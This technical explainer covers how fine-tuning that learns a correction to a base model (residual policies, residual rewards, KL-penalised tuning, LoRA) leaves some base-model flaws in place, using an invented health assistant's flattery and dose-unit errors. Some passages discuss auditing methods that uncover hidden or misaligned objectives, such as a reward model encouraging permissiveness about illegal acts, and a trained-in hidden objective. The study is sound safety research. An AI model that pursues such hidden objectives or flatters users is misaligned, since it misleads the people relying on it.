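# Which flaws of a base model survive when fine-tuning learns only a correction

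## Base models, corrections and inherited flaws

Fine-tuning is the further training of a machine-learning model that has already learned from other data. Much of it keeps the original model, the *base model*, and estimates only a difference from it, the *correction*. This saves data because the model doesn't have to relearn what it already does well, but nothing in the process specifically targets faults that the new data do not expose. A *correction-only learner* estimates the difference and leaves the rest of the base model unchanged, including its faults.

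### Policies, rewards and preferences

A *policy* is a rule that turns a situation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. A robot controller that maps joint angles to motor commands is a policy. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) describes a language model as a policy that takes a prompt and randomly generates a response. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers Canberra with 95% probability and Sydney with 5%, those probabilities are its policy for that prompt.

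*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a vast body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about senators, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been fine-tuned, answers in two sentences and stops.

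How much of the final model comes from the base depends on how extensive the fine-tuning is. Lambert describes the view that fine-tuning mostly draws out abilities learned in pretraining. He thinks this view fits light fine-tuning better than the heavy reinforcement learning that now takes a growing share of compute at the frontier. Similarly, the idea of fine-tuning as a correction to the base fits a small adapter or a short round of preference training well, but fits long additional training less well.

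A *reward* is a number that scores an action or a response. In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García et al., 2025), a toy car gets a reward of 10 for coming close to its goal, −1 for coming too close to an obstacle and 0 otherwise. Nobody can write such a rule for a good conversation, so developers use people's choices between pairs of responses to train a *reward model*, a network that scores responses.

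The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a person picks the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If two responses to the same prompt have rewards of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being preferred. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same chance, so comparisons can reveal only the difference between the rewards, not their absolute level. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that training adjusts the rewards until the predicted win rates match the rates at which people chose each response.

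The last piece is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler), which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. If the original model splits its answers evenly between two responses and the tuned model splits them 90 to 10, it is about 0.37. It becomes infinite if the tuned model gives any probability to a response that the original never produces.

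### Four forms of correction

The plainest form is a **residual action**. Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, took a hand-written controller for a robot arm, left it alone, and trained a second policy whose output they added to the controller's:

$$u = \pi_H(s_{\mathrm{m}}) + \pi_\theta(s_{\mathrm{m}}, s_{\mathrm{o}}).$$

Here $s_{\mathrm{m}}$ is the state of the robot and $s_{\mathrm{o}}$ is the state of the objects around it, which the hand-written controller $\pi_H$ does not use. The task was to slot a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. With the blocks straight, the controller succeeded in 20 out of 20 trials, both alone and with the learned correction. With the blocks tilted, it succeeded in 2 out of 20 trials alone and 15 out of 20 with the correction, after about three hours of training on the real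 robot. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) independently reached the same design in *Residual Policy Learning* and improved imperfect controllers on six simulated tasks.

Johannink and colleagues also injected a constant bias into the control signal, and the learned part cancelled it. Conditions were close to ideal for fine-tuning to remove this base flaw, because the bias was present at every step of training, it lowered the reward each time, and the learned action could directly counteract it.

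In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), a person nudges a robot arm with a handheld controller while a pretrained policy runs, and the learner treats the difference between the nudged action and the base policy's action as an example of a correction. The learned correction acts only when a gate opens, and it moves the arm's seven joints along a few directions drawn from the human nudges. The base policy always controls the gripper. If that policy closes the gripper too early, the arm may learn to move in a way that compensates, but more nudges will not change the rule that closes the gripper. This flaw lies outside the learner's *correction class*, which is the set of corrections it can represent.

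A **residual reward** adds the correction to the reward function, so it changes behaviour only once a policy has trained on the new reward. Cao and colleagues start with a prior reward $r^0$ and learn a second term $r'$ from preferences, giving a total of $r^0 + r'$. The prior may be an engineer's guess, a function written by a language model or a reward inferred from demonstrations. On two simulated manipulation tasks, robots trained on the prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time. Adding the learned term raised success to 100%.

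The third form, **tuning under a KL penalty**, is the common one for language models. It seeks the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, usually the base or a lightly tuned copy, and $\beta$ is the *penalty strength*. Developers add the penalty to keep the model fluent and to stop it from exploiting errors in the reward model. Nothing here stays frozen. Every weight may change, and the penalty only puts a price on changes of behaviour.

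Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, show that under certain assumptions, tuning with this KL penalty produces a policy that is optimal for the new reward plus whatever reward the base was already optimal for. The main assumption is that the base is a *maximum-entropy* policy, one that picks better actions exponentially more often without always picking the best. Real bases satisfy this only roughly. Wang and colleagues took a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run forward and tuned it to move sideways as well, with a penalty strength of 0.0001. Its score on the original task fell from 4,581 to 369, while a policy trained on both rewards from the start scored 3,543. They attribute the gap to the broken assumptions. The result is also a reason not to assume that using a KL penalty is enough to preserve a base's skills or flaws.

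The fourth form is a **low-rank change of weights**. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the standard version, which freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{k}\,BA.$$

The rank $k$ is small and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but a rank-8 update to it has only 65,536 trainable parameters. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. By default $B$ starts at zero, so the tuned model is identical to the base model when training begins. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) cites earlier work that found LoRA to "learn less but forget less" than full fine-tuning. The rank limit applies to everything the base model learned, so it can preserve the model's flaws as well as what it got right.

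Practitioners combine these forms. For example, a team may train a reward model as a low-rank update to a base model, then use that reward model to tune a policy under a KL penalty, with the same base model as the reference.

### What a flaw is, and what it means for one to remain

Any policy can be described by a reward function under which its behaviour would be optimal. A base model's *implicit objective* is such a function, though the term doesn't imply that the model pursues anything. For the model that answers Canberra 95% of the time, the implicit objective scores Canberra higher than Sydney by a certain amount.

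A *flaw* is a difference between the base's implicit objective and the objective its developers intend. In *MEReQ*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) write a human expert's reward as the base policy's reward plus a residual, and expect the residual to have zero weight on every feature where the expert and the base already agree. The perfect correction is therefore the flaw with its sign reversed. If the flaw is $d = r_{\mathrm{base}} - r_{\mathrm{intended}}$ and fine-tuning contributes a correction $c$ on the same scale, then $d + c$ remains. The flaw is gone if this sum is the same for every response to a prompt, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which response is chosen. For the same reason, the whole flaw survives if $c$ is the same for every response. Between these cases, some fraction of the flaw survives, called the *remaining share*.

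This definition concerns behaviour, not how much of the network has changed. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight without removing a flaw, while a small adapter can remove one completely. The definition also covers errors caused by ignorance. If a base model writes "milligrams" where it should write "micrograms" because its training text was poor, its implicit objective scores the wrong unit higher, and the definition applies without assuming any preference for overdoses.

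Real policies don't exactly optimize any simple objective, and, as Chen and colleagues note, several reward functions can produce the same optimal policy. It is therefore safest to describe a flaw as a comparison, such as the base model favoring one response over another by too much on a given prompt.

### Counting the base once or twice

Two learners can receive identical preferences and add a learned reward to the same base, yet behave in opposite ways, depending on whether the base's objective was in the model during learning.

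In a hypothetical example, a base model gives a flattering answer 88% of the time and a plain one 12%. The *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, is 2 in favour of flattery. People shown both answers choose the plain one 73% of the time, which under the Bradley-Terry model means a reward gap of 1 in favour of plainness. The example assumes that data are plentiful and that log-odds and rewards are on the same scale, with $\beta = 1$.

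A *fitted residual* is a correction learned with the base's objective already in the model. To match people's choices, the learner must add 3 points for plainness to the base's 2 points for flattery, and the tuned model then gives the plain answer 73% of the time. An *added reward* is learned on its own and then combined with the base. The labels are right, and the learner correctly finds 1 point for plainness from them. But adding the base's 2 points for flattery leaves flattery ahead by 1, so the tuned model still flatters 73% of the time.

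Cao and colleagues fit a residual by putting the sum $r^0 + r'$ into the Bradley-Terry formula and training only $r'$. The standard recipe for language models produces an added reward, because the reward model learns from preferences alone and the base enters afterward through the KL penalty. You can't reliably tell from a method's name which kind of reward it uses. Chen and colleagues and *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) both update their policies with residual Q-learning, a technique that improves a policy for an extra reward without knowing the original one. Chen and colleagues' extra reward is a residual, because they infer it using a model of the expert that includes the base's own reward. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* uses an added reward, a penalty of 1 whenever someone hits the emergency stop, which it adds to the base's reward.

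Adding a new reward to the original is right when the new requirement supplements the old ones. For example, Wang and colleagues penalise a running robot for bending one joint, as if its motor were damaged, but still want it to run. Adding causes problems when the learned reward already expresses everything people want.

### An assistant with three flaws

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model into an assistant for a health service, using 20,000 labelled pairs of responses. The assistant, numbers and flaws are invented, but one of the flaws closely resembles one measured in real models.

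- **Flattery.** The base praises users and agrees with them too readily. It does so every day, and 4,000 of the labelled pairs set a flattering answer against a plainer one.
- **A value tilt.** When a question touches on what matters in life, the base leans slightly towards achievement and independence over family and friendship. Only 150 pairs bear on this, and the labellers were usually judging something else.
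- **A dose-unit error.** In one of the languages the service uses, the base sometimes writes milligrams for micrograms, a thousandfold mistake. Questions about doses in that language are rare, and not one appears in the *correction data*, the preferences, interventions, demonstrations or scores from which the correction is learned.

The value tilt is modelled on a finding by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They scored every token in the vocabularies of ten leading reward models as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Compared with reward models built on Google's Gemma, those built on Meta's Llama ranked words of agency, such as "success", higher and words of communion, such as "love", lower. The pretrained models underneath showed the same split. When Christian and colleagues trained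 their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In further runs, more preference data reduced the gap, but it took around 100,000 pairs to bring the two bases close together.

The invented assistant's reward model also starts from a language model, so it may share the tilt it is supposed to correct. However, Christian and colleagues worked mostly with one-word answers, and their own reward models had only two or three billion parameters. A difference in word rankings also may not lead to a difference in the advice a patient receives.

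The three flaws differ in frequency, size and *coverage*, which is how well the correction data represent them. The data cover flattery well, but an added reward may still leave much of it in place. The data don't cover the dose-unit error at all in the affected language, so that error can disappear only if the model applies something it learned elsewhere.

To predict what happens to each flaw, a developer first has to recover the base model's implicit objective, at least on the comparisons that matter. The developer then writes down how the training method combines that objective with the correction, including whether the base is counted once or twice. The developer can then estimate how much of each flaw will remain, test the estimate on the tuned model with targeted prompts, and repair what is left.

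## Recovering the base model's implicit objective

A developer has to infer a base model's implicit objective from the model's behaviour. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds a good policy, while *inverse reinforcement learning* starts from a policy and finds a reward that would explain it. Part of this is easy with a language model, because anyone who has the weights can compute the probability of any response.

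### From probabilities to rewards

Take a single choice first. A maximum-entropy policy maximises its expected reward plus a bonus for randomness, with a weight $\lambda$ on the bonus. The best such policy for a prompt $x$ is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \pi(y\mid x) + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

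The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison between responses. For the model that answers Canberra 95% of the time and Sydney 5%, Canberra's score under the implicit objective is higher than Sydney's by $\lambda \log(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9 if $\lambda = 1$.

Language models write one token at a time, and each token affects what can follow. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the reward for writing token $a$ after text $s$, plus the value of everything expected afterwards, and let $V(s)$ be the value of the text before that token. The best policy then satisfies

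$$\lambda \log \pi(a\mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

The right-hand side is the token's *advantage*, so log-probabilities give advantages up to the scale $\lambda$. An advantage combines the reward for the token itself with the expected value of what follows. If a model rarely opens with "Unfortunately", we can't tell from that probability alone whether the word itself scores badly or the sentences that usually follow it do.

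*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removes this difficulty by adding up the rewards of all the tokens in a complete response. The intermediate values cancel, leaving the log-probability of the whole response plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Long responses tend to score low whatever their content, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. It helps to compare responses that differ only in the suspected flaw, such as the same sentence with "micrograms" and with "milligrams".

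Li and colleagues call the recovered score an *endogenous reward* and tested it as a judge of responses. On RM-Bench, a collection of response pairs in which one is known to be better, the reward they recovered from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 70.2% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the best of four reward models trained on preferences. The endogenous reward was much more accurate on chat (84.7%) than on code (53.2%, close to guessing). Qwen's developers had already tuned that model to follow instructions, so a purely pretrained base might do worse.

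The endogenous reward is high for whatever was common in the training text, including common mistakes. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward, which raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. They warn that such training could amplify a model's biases, because it would reward false or harmful outputs that fit the model's learned patterns.

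### The difference between two models as a reward

The same algebra works on pairs of models. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ give some probability to the same responses, then

$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

is the reward that would turn the first model into the second under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The constant $c(x)$ can take any value for each prompt. Suppose a second model answers Canberra 80% of the time and Sydney 20%. With $\beta = 1$, the log-ratio is about −0.17 for Canberra and 1.39 for Sydney, so the reward that would produce the second model from the first puts Sydney ahead by about 1.6 points. Taking that from the original 2.9 leaves 1.4, which is the log-odds of 80 to 20.

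Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, applied this token by token. They trained a small language model, Pythia 2.8B, on human preferences between summaries, then took the log-ratios of its token probabilities to those of the model from before that training. One summary described a $38,000 job offer for an entry-level position, and an altered copy changed this to a $250,000 offer for a management position. The log-ratios changed at the altered tokens and hardly anywhere else, although people had compared only whole summaries. This is a single worked example, but it suggests that log-ratios can locate a difference inside a response.

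Log-ratios can compare two models even if neither is derived from the other. Christian and colleagues took them between Gemma and Llama language models. Whatever the two models share cancels out, which makes their differences easy to see but hides any flaw they have in common. Where the models differ, the log-ratio doesn't show which one is flawed. The log-ratio of the base to another model would be the base's flaw only if the other model already behaved as intended.

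### Junk tokens and the mixture-weighted log-ratio

Ranking every token by its log-ratio gives a poor list because tokens that neither model would ever give as an answer can rank near the top. Nearly all of the 85,517 tokens shared by the Gemma and Llama vocabularies are of this kind. A stray symbol with a probability of one in a trillion under one model and one in a quintillion under the other has an absolute log-ratio of 13.8. A word that goes from 10% to 60% has a log-ratio of only 1.8, though any user would notice that change.

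Christian and colleagues repair this with the *mixture-weighted log-ratio*, or MWLR, which multiplies the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. Writing $p$ and $q$ for its probabilities under the first and second model,

$$\mathrm{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

The word now scores 0.63 and the symbol about seven trillionths.

Christian and colleagues tested whether such a score can find a known change by making an "authoritarian" copy of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They chose ten words, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty", and fine-tuned the model on 360 examples that gave these words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The altered model answered all nine held-out questions with one of the ten words. The researchers then compared eight ways of scoring the difference between the original and altered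 models. When the prompts had the same chat formatting as the training examples, four of the scores, including MWLR, ranked all ten words in their top ten. Without that formatting, MWLR tied for best with a version weighted only by the second model's probability. The researchers preferred MWLR because swapping the two models reverses its ranking.

This was a fairly easy test, since the fine-tuning had changed the model's answers completely. For real models, Christian and colleagues used the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They paired Gemma 2 models with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters and, for all 21 pairings, computed the implicit reward that would turn the Gemma model into the Llama model. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and "Love" was always among the bottom two tokens. The gap between the two words grew with the size of the Gemma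 model.

The 21 pairings are not fully independent, because they reuse three Gemma and seven Llama models. All ten were instruction-tuned, though the pretrained versions of two of them showed a similar split in their log-probabilities. The lists also contain awkward entries. In the comparison of the two smallest models that Christian and colleagues list in full, "Friend" came sixth on the Llama side, although friendship belongs with love among the values of communion. Fragments such as "Un" and "Har" also ranked high. A fragment's score, like any advantage, depends partly on the words the model would write after it.

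MWLR is best used to search for differences. Because of its weighting, it is no longer the reward that turns one model into the other, so the raw log-ratio is the right measure of how large a suspicious difference is. The weighting also hides rare faults. If a base model writes the wrong dose unit once in 1,000 answers and a better model does so once in 100,000, the log-ratio is 4.6 but the MWLR is only 0.002. A developer worried about a rare and dangerous error has to test for that error specifically.

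### What behaviour cannot reveal

Even perfect knowledge of a policy doesn't fully determine the reward. The reward's **scale** can't be recovered, because a gap of 2.9 points with $\lambda = 1$ and a gap of 29 points with $\lambda = 10$ give exactly the same probabilities. This does little harm for a KL-penalised learner, because the developer's choice of $\beta$ fixes how much the base's log-probabilities count against the new reward. **Constants added to the reward for each prompt** can't be recovered either, so we can infer from the base's probabilities which answer to a question scores higher, but not whether one question is better to receive than another.

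The third ambiguity concerns sequences of choices. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can give every state a number, called its *potential*, and add the change in potential to the reward for each step without changing which policies are best. They developed this **potential-based shaping** as a way to give a learner helpful hints. For anyone inferring a reward from behaviour, it means that many different rewards fit equally well. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count them for maximum-entropy policies. Choose any value $v(s)$ for each state, and exactly one reward function yields both those values and the observed policy:

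$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big].$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much the next step counts relative to this one. An environment with 50 states leaves 50 numbers undetermined.

In a constructed example, a robot is in one of two rooms, A or B, and can stay or move to the other. Here $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

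| Choice | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| In A, stay | 0 | 0 |
| In A, move to B | 0 | −1.8 |
| In B, stay | 0 | 0.2 |
| In B, move to A | 0 | 2 |

The first reward gives the robot no reason to prefer either action, so it picks each one half the time. Under the second, being in B is worth 2 points more than being in A, but the 1.8-point penalty for going there exactly cancels the benefit (0.9 × 2). The robot again picks each action half the time in both rooms, so we can't tell which of the two rewards it has, however long we watch it.

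If the door is locked, a robot in A that tries to move stays where it is but still receives any penalty for trying. It keeps trying half the time with the first reward, but only 14% of the time with the second.

An assistant that tries to book a train may get a ticket or an error message, and its behaviour reveals only the average reward over the two, weighted by their odds. If the odds change, the old average doesn't determine the new one. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that for every action whose odds have changed, and for any value, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value on average in the new setting. The proof requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as on the action. The result matters little for a model that only writes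 text, since adding a token to a text has one possible outcome, but it matters much more for an agent that uses tools.

More varied evidence narrows the range of possible rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that watching the same agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine its reward up to a constant, provided the reward is the same in both. *LC-ERD* (2026) instead selects the smallest reward, by a mathematical measure of size, that fits a language model's probabilities. This gives a unique answer, but only by convention, since the model's behaviour doesn't favour the smallest reward over the others that fit.

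The last gap is **inputs that nobody has tried**. Skalse and colleagues find that samples of behaviour place no constraint on rewards in situations the policy never reaches. A developer with the weights can compute probabilities on any prompt, but someone still has to think of it. A developer who has only sampled answers can easily miss rare behaviour. If 1,000 answers contain no wrong dose unit, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. If all 1,000 are in English, they are very weak evidence about the health assistant's errors in another language.

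### Does a base model have an objective at all?

It may seem wrong to credit a pretrained model with an objective, because the people who wrote its training text wanted many different things. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) describes pretraining as a form of imitation. A model that flatters 88% of the time may have learned from people 88% of whom flattered, even if none of them valued flattery at 2 points more than plainness.

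The objection is less of a problem for the algebra, which needs only an *as-if* objective. Rafailov and colleagues show that any language model's outputs are optimal for some reward over tokens, though that reward may be strange or uneven. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a related result about maximum-likelihood training, which makes the observed data as probable as possible and includes next-token prediction. Such training is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning over rewards of the form $\lambda \log p$, and the proof doesn't assume that the people who produced the data were optimising anything. The objection is a more serious problem for Li and colleagues' error bounds, which assume that the training text came from a single expert acting optimally for one true reward.

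Treating the base model as if it had an objective is enough to predict the effect of fine-tuning on a given prompt. If the log-odds for flattery are 2, a correction must lower them by 2 to make the two answers equally likely, regardless of what produced the original log-odds.

The reply stops working when the prompt changes. If the flatterers in the crowd all wrote on social media and the plain speakers all wrote in medical journals, a prompt in the style of a journal would get plain answers nearly every time. A developer who had taken the 2 points as a fixed taste for flattery would wrongly expect flattery. An as-if reward exists for the new prompt too, but the developer can compute it only after seeing the model's probabilities there. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace this concern to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that patterns in people's past decisions are a poor guide to what they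 will do under a new policy. A reward that merely reproduces old behaviour is likewise a poor guide to what the model will do on a new prompt.

Every policy is optimal for some reward, so finding such a reward is no evidence that the model has a goal. A more demanding test is to fix a simple objective in advance and measure how well it accounts for the behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) does this for a given utility function, for example one that gives a mouse +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 otherwise. For each level of success the mouse could achieve, the paper constructs the most random policy that achieves that level. It then uses these policies to judge whether the mouse's actual success is likely to be an accident. A developer can similarly test a suspected flaw, such as a tilt towards flattery, by estimating it on one set of prompts and using the estimate to predict the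 tilt on another. If the prediction fails, the recovered objective is only a record of separate comparisons.

### Inferring objectives from changes during training

A base model's probabilities describe it at a single point in training, whereas other methods track how behaviour changes during fine-tuning. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) introduces Obj-Disco, which uses copies of a model saved during reward-based training to describe the training reward as a weighted list of objectives in plain English.

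Obj-Disco builds the list one item at a time. It first finds the prompts where the current list explains the reward worst. A language model reads the responses to those prompts from successive copies and proposes descriptions of what is changing. The program keeps the proposal that most reduces the unexplained part of the reward. It then checks that other language models can score responses consistently from the description alone, and that those scores follow a smooth trend over training.

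To test a finished list, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin trained a new model on the listed objectives and scored it with the original reward. It reached over 90% of the score of a model trained directly on the original reward, with both artificial rewards and open-source reward models. When they examined a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness, one of the objectives Obj-Disco found was increased permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts. Over 34 runs, it found a misaligned objective of some kind 58.8% of the time, compared with 44.1% for a hand-written list of 15 candidate objectives and 0% for asking a language model to read a sample of responses. The intermediate copies seem to matter, though the samples are small. Obj-Disco found the misaligned behaviour in three of four trials with the full series, and in one of four with only the first and last copies.

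Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin also cite earlier work by Marks and colleagues, who trained a hidden objective into a model and had separate teams try to find it. Unlike that exercise, which had a single known answer, Obj-Disco starts without one.

Obj-Disco describes what the reward pushes a model towards, so it is a tool for studying the correction. It needs an explicit training reward, and it accepts only objectives whose scores change in a regular way during training. In the health assistant, it might reveal that the reward model scores achievement above family or rewards flattery. It would probably miss the dose-unit error, because no training example involves that error and its rate may stay flat throughout training. The developer would have to find it in the base model's own probabilities.

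## Writing down the combined objective

Once a developer knows how strongly the base model favours each response, the next step is to work out how fine-tuning combines this with the new reward. For fine-tuning with a KL penalty, a few lines of algebra give the exact answer.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

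Because $r(y)=\beta\log\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, both sums fit under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}.$$

This would be a KL divergence if the terms in the denominator summed to one. Call their sum $Z$ and divide by it to get a proper policy:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big).$$

The objective is then $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when the two policies agree, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy. It is the base policy multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of steps.

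Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule, with the base as the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence, and the tuned policy as the updated belief. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They also note that sampling from the base and discarding unacceptable responses can approximate such a target without training. So if $\pi^*$ contains a flaw, a better training algorithm won't remove it.

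Taking the ratio of two responses' probabilities removes $Z$:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

The new log-odds are the base's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$. Most of what follows comes from this one line.

### What the log-odds formula implies

**Responses with equal reward keep their relative odds from the base model.** If a reward model gives the same score to an answer whether it says "micrograms" or "milligrams", the second term is zero. If the base model gets the unit right nine times for every error, the fine-tuned model at the optimum will too, whatever the value of $\beta$.

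An error can become more common after tuning even if the odds between right and wrong answers stay fixed. In a hypothetical example, a base model refuses to answer a dose question 90% of the time, answers correctly 9% of the time and gives the wrong unit 1% of the time. The reward model scores either answer 1 point higher than a refusal, and $\beta=0.25$. After tuning, the model refuses 14% of the time, answers correctly 77% of the time and gives the wrong unit 9% of the time. The odds of a right answer against a wrong one are still nine to one, but the error is almost nine times as common as before.

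A flaw usually covers many responses, since there are countless ways to flatter someone. For two classes of response $A$ and $B$, summing the formula over each class gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\times\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\exp(r/\beta)\mid A]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\exp(r/\beta)\mid B]}.$$

Tuning can change the odds of flattery even when flattering and plain answers have the same average reward, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores. Suppose plain answers all score 1, while half of the flattering answers score 0 and half score 2. With $\beta=0.5$, tuning multiplies the odds of flattery by about 3.8. A reward model that scores flattery erratically can therefore make flattery more likely without favouring it on average.

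**Responses with zero probability stay at zero**, because multiplying zero by any reward factor gives zero, but language models rarely assign an exact zero. In theory, at $\beta=0.1$, a response with a probability of one in a trillion needs a reward advantage of only about 2.8 to become as likely as one that was nearly certain. But reinforcement learning rewards only the responses that the model produces during training, and it would almost never produce this one.

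**The penalty strength $\beta$ divides the correction but does not change the base model's term.** Suppose a base model favours a flawed response by 99 to 1, and the developer wants odds of 99 to 1 against it. The log-odds must change by $2\log 99$, or about 9.19, so the reward gap must be 9.19 times $\beta$. If the reward comes from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to many labels, we can convert that gap into the share of people who must prefer the better response.

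| Penalty strength | Reward gap needed | Share of people preferring the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.19 | 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 71% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 52% |

When the penalty is weak, a modest majority in the labels is enough to overturn a strong habit of the base model. This helps correct flaws that the labels cover, but not the dose-unit error, because a reward gap of zero is still zero after division by 0.01.

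The formula also applies only to prompts that appear in tuning. The objective averages over those prompts, so a missing prompt contributes neither reward nor penalty. The tuned model's behaviour on a missing prompt depends on how changes to its weights generalise. The base model's behaviour is a sensible first guess, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

### Why more data doesn't fix an added reward

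Suppose people prefer response A to response B by 60 to 40, the base model gives A a probability of 20% and B 80%, and $\beta=1$. The target is a model that gives A 60% and B 40%, matching people's preferences.

With an added reward, the learned gap is $\log(60/40)$, or about 0.41. The tuned model multiplies the base model's odds of A, 0.25, by 1.5 to get 0.375, so it answers A about 27% of the time. More data will make the estimate of 0.41 more precise but won't move the result from about 27%.

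With a fitted residual, the learned gap is about 1.79, which multiplies the base's odds by six and brings A to 60%. This requires comparisons that cover both responses and a correction class that can distinguish them. Chen and colleagues get the same effect when learning from human interventions, because their estimate of the residual stops changing only once the combined policy matches the expert on the chosen features.

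With the added reward, the developer could bring A to 60% on this prompt by lowering $\beta$ to about 0.23. But on another prompt, where people also prefer A by 60 to 40 and the base model already matches that split, the same $\beta$ would push A to 90%. No single penalty strength gives the right split on both prompts.

*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, is easy to misread on this point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put the log-ratio reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ into the Bradley-Terry formula and so trained the policy directly on preferences with no separate reward model. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

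$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

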